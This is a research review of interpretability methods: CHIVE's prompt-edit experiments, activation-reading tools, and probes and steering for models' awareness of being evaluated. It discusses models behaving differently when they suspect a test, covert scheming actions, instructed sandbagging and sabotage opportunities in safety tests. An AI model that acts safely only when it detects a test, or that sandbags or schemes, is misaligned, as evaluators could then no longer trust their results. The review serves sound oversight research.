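CHIVE runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. One prompt was a request to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma 3 27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 when it is 2 to 11.

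An agent based on Opus then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior still occurs. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, which here was that Gemma relied on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic. A full investigation costs about two dollars.

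Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong, so they test only against the measured outcomes. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they exclude claims where the change fell in between. With 30 responses per measurement, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the gap between the thresholds means that few claims are mislabeled because of noise.

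Each experiment samples new responses, so it measures the average effect of changing the prompt rather than a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. For most purposes, the average is more useful. CHIVE automates the search for conditions like the instruction that reversed the w × c unit, but it explains a model's behavior, not its components.

### Tools that read activations

The team used these claims to test three interpretability tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times to examine the target model's activations.

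An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations given to it as input. A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced this tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions indicate that Claude has planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before writing it. The third tool was a sparse autoencoder with labeled features.

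The table shows the AUROC of each predictor on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, including repetitions with two other companies' models as predictors.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
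| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The team also varied how many calls Opus could make and how many tokens it could examine. The difference from using the transcript alone stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

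### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but the transcript already showed both. Predicting the edit's effect required knowing whether that part of the prompt caused the behavior. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcript, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

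The descriptions sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, when asked for a small model to build a chatbot with. The proposed edit added to the prompt that the chatbot must respond in natural language. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly predicted that the edit would make no difference.

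In another case, the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behavior. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

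Overall, the descriptions made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did have an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal claims may require access to the model's weights or circuits, but they also say that the activations may contain the causal link and that better tools could find it. They did not let the predictors edit prompts or activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictors had to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to ablation, patching or steering.

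The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, where researchers train a hidden quirk into a model and an auditor tries to discover it. In one game, the model had learned to conceal a secret word, and an auditor could find it by looking for concepts that were active in the model but absent from the prompt. That strategy fails on CHIVE's cases because the cause of the behavior is in the prompt, along with hundreds of unrelated words.

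### Training a model to predict its own responses

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. They showed a model its own transcript, asked whether a given edit would change its behavior, and trained it on the measured answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, which came from investigations the larger model had run on itself.

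The training carried over to planted hints, although the training data did not target them. In one test, users asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that it would have judged differently without the user's opinion. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. With hints on multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still raised many false alarms. The larger model almost never raised a false alarm, but it identified only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered and 45% of those where a hint had.

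On new CHIVE claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. This also held for transcripts from Petri, a tool in which one language model acts out test scenarios with another.

These models had probably learned how the target tends to behave rather than how to inspect their own activations. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's responses as well as Qwen did. The reverse was also true. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong models, although they helped weak ones predict the effects of edits.

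### When no clean edit exists

Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, gives the best argument for the tools in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the team's summary of the work. He points out that CHIVE includes only behaviors that somebody can explain by editing the prompt, so methods that use only inputs and outputs are bound to do well on it. He expects interpretability to help most where no such edit is available.

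His main example is a model that refrains from seriously harming someone because it has recognized a safety test, without writing that down. In principle, researchers could make the test more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person. If every version still looks like a test, researchers can learn little from the model's good behavior about what it would do in a real situation, and its activations may be the only evidence available.

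The argument is sound, and it limits what CHIVE can show about the tools. But in the case it describes, nobody can check the tools' output. The conclusion that a model behaved well because it suspected a test is a causal claim, and the tools failed to support causal claims when the team could check them. The team recommends treating such claims as suggestive only.

Supporters of the tools also argue that they are good for generating hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of four odd behaviors from the natural-language autoencoder paper, but not the causes found with the tool. Each model named the right cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

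A reading such as "this is an evaluation" has the same limitation. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports readings like this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. These readings don't establish that Claude would have written different code for a real customer.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behavior, at least when the model writes the suspicion down. The review *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment on tests for scheming in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. Researchers can edit written reasoning, but for suspicion that a model never writes down, they have mostly used probes.

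### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Llama 3.3 70B. They built their main probe from pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was being evaluated, with the answer filled in as "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The probe's direction was the average difference in activations between the two copies. On a standard set of test and deployment prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

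They then applied the probe to four collections of prompts for testing deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as tests, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance and 81% of those about role-play, but only 37% of those in the fourth collection, whose prompts were short and more realistic.

Steering gave much weaker results. The researchers told Llama to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. The best sparse autoencoder feature recovered 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 22%, so the effect may have come from general disruption. Llama was underperforming because it was told to, not because it suspected a test, so there was little reason to expect a direction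 for test awareness to restore its accuracy.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, the direction separated WildChat prompts from those in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but at some other layers it scored below 0.5, particularly in the Olmo models.

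The probe's score was a poor predictor of whether a model would mention being tested. A judge model found no such mention in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty benchmark. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

In three of the four models tested, steering toward the evaluation side made the models talk more about tests, raising their average score by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on the judge's scale from 0 to 3. Results in the fourth were irregular. The experiment didn't measure whether steering also changed how safely the models behaved. The direction may only promote the vocabulary of evaluation, since the two sets of prompts differed in that vocabulary.

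*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also found that steering vectors were less effective than prompts, in a model that produces a particular marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was deployed had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test.

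### A test, or the style of a test

Unlike ordinary requests, many benchmarks have numbered options and a fixed layout, so a probe could separate the two by format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by having another model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that a probe classified as an evaluation.

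| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without that format, had almost no effect on the probe's output.

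The second probe used mixed fitting, which had worked in the game with allies and rivals. Its success is harder to interpret, because Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four collections. The casual test prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and little marked them as tests. The probe may have learned to recognize each collection, much as a simple classifier in the BERT study could tell which dataset a sentence came from. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as an evaluation, so Nguyen and colleagues' finding that safety tests look like tests may not extend to other probes and tests.

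A direction built from matched pairs can still separate test prompts by style. This weakens Heidari and colleagues' argument that style is unlikely to dominate their direction because their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined the standard set on which Nguyen and colleagues had scored their probe. A classifier that only counted words separated the set's two halves with an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier was trained on the labels, so its score isn't fairly comparable with the probe's, but it shows how many superficial cues were available.

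Noël then constructed directions with no consistent connection to evaluation, using a set of 204 question pairs from which Manek (2026) had built probes in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. Noël took the differences between paired questions and reversed the sign of randomly chosen ones before averaging them all. In four Qwen models, the resulting directions exceeded chance by 70% to 116% of the margin achieved by Manek's published probes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published AUROC was 0.690, while Noël's directions averaged 0.703 or 0.720, depending on the prompt format.

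The wording of the prompts used to build a probe affected its scores more than the choice of model did. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of describing ordinary use, and kept the task text identical. Over the 36 pairs, the correlation between model size and probe score across the four models ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. One earlier study had reported that evaluation awareness grows steadily with size, while Manek found no such trend, and Noël could get a positive or negative correlation by choosing the wording. Differences between models that held across wordings accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Four models are too few to estimate that percentage precisely, but two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations.

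Given these results, an AUROC above 0.7 on benchmark and chat prompts is weak evidence for a representation of "this is a test". The results don't rule out that models can recognize tests.

### Real deployment transcripts

A better comparison would use the same tasks in both settings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, came close to this at the UK's AI Security Institute. They collected transcripts of institute staff using the coding agent Claude Code, summarized the tasks, and had a simulated user and simulated tools recreate them. They showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

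The models could still identify the institute's actual safety tests, in which they had opportunities to sabotage AI research. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable when a test involves a task that models are rarely given in practice. But if the same task occurred in deployment, it should raise the same suspicion there, so the test would still be representative.

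This study and *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which has 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment, both question models without reading their activations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests. This is reassuring only about what the model writes, because Heidari and colleagues found that a model's written remarks are a poor guide to what a probe detects.

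None of these studies shows that an explanation of a component based on tests fails in deployment. Devbunova and Noël give a reason to expect such failures by showing that probes meant to detect tests can detect the style of the test prompts instead, but they used public datasets and rewritten prompts. A direct test would take a probe or feature label derived from evaluation transcripts, apply it unchanged to deployment transcripts of the same tasks, and ablate the component in both settings to compare the effects.
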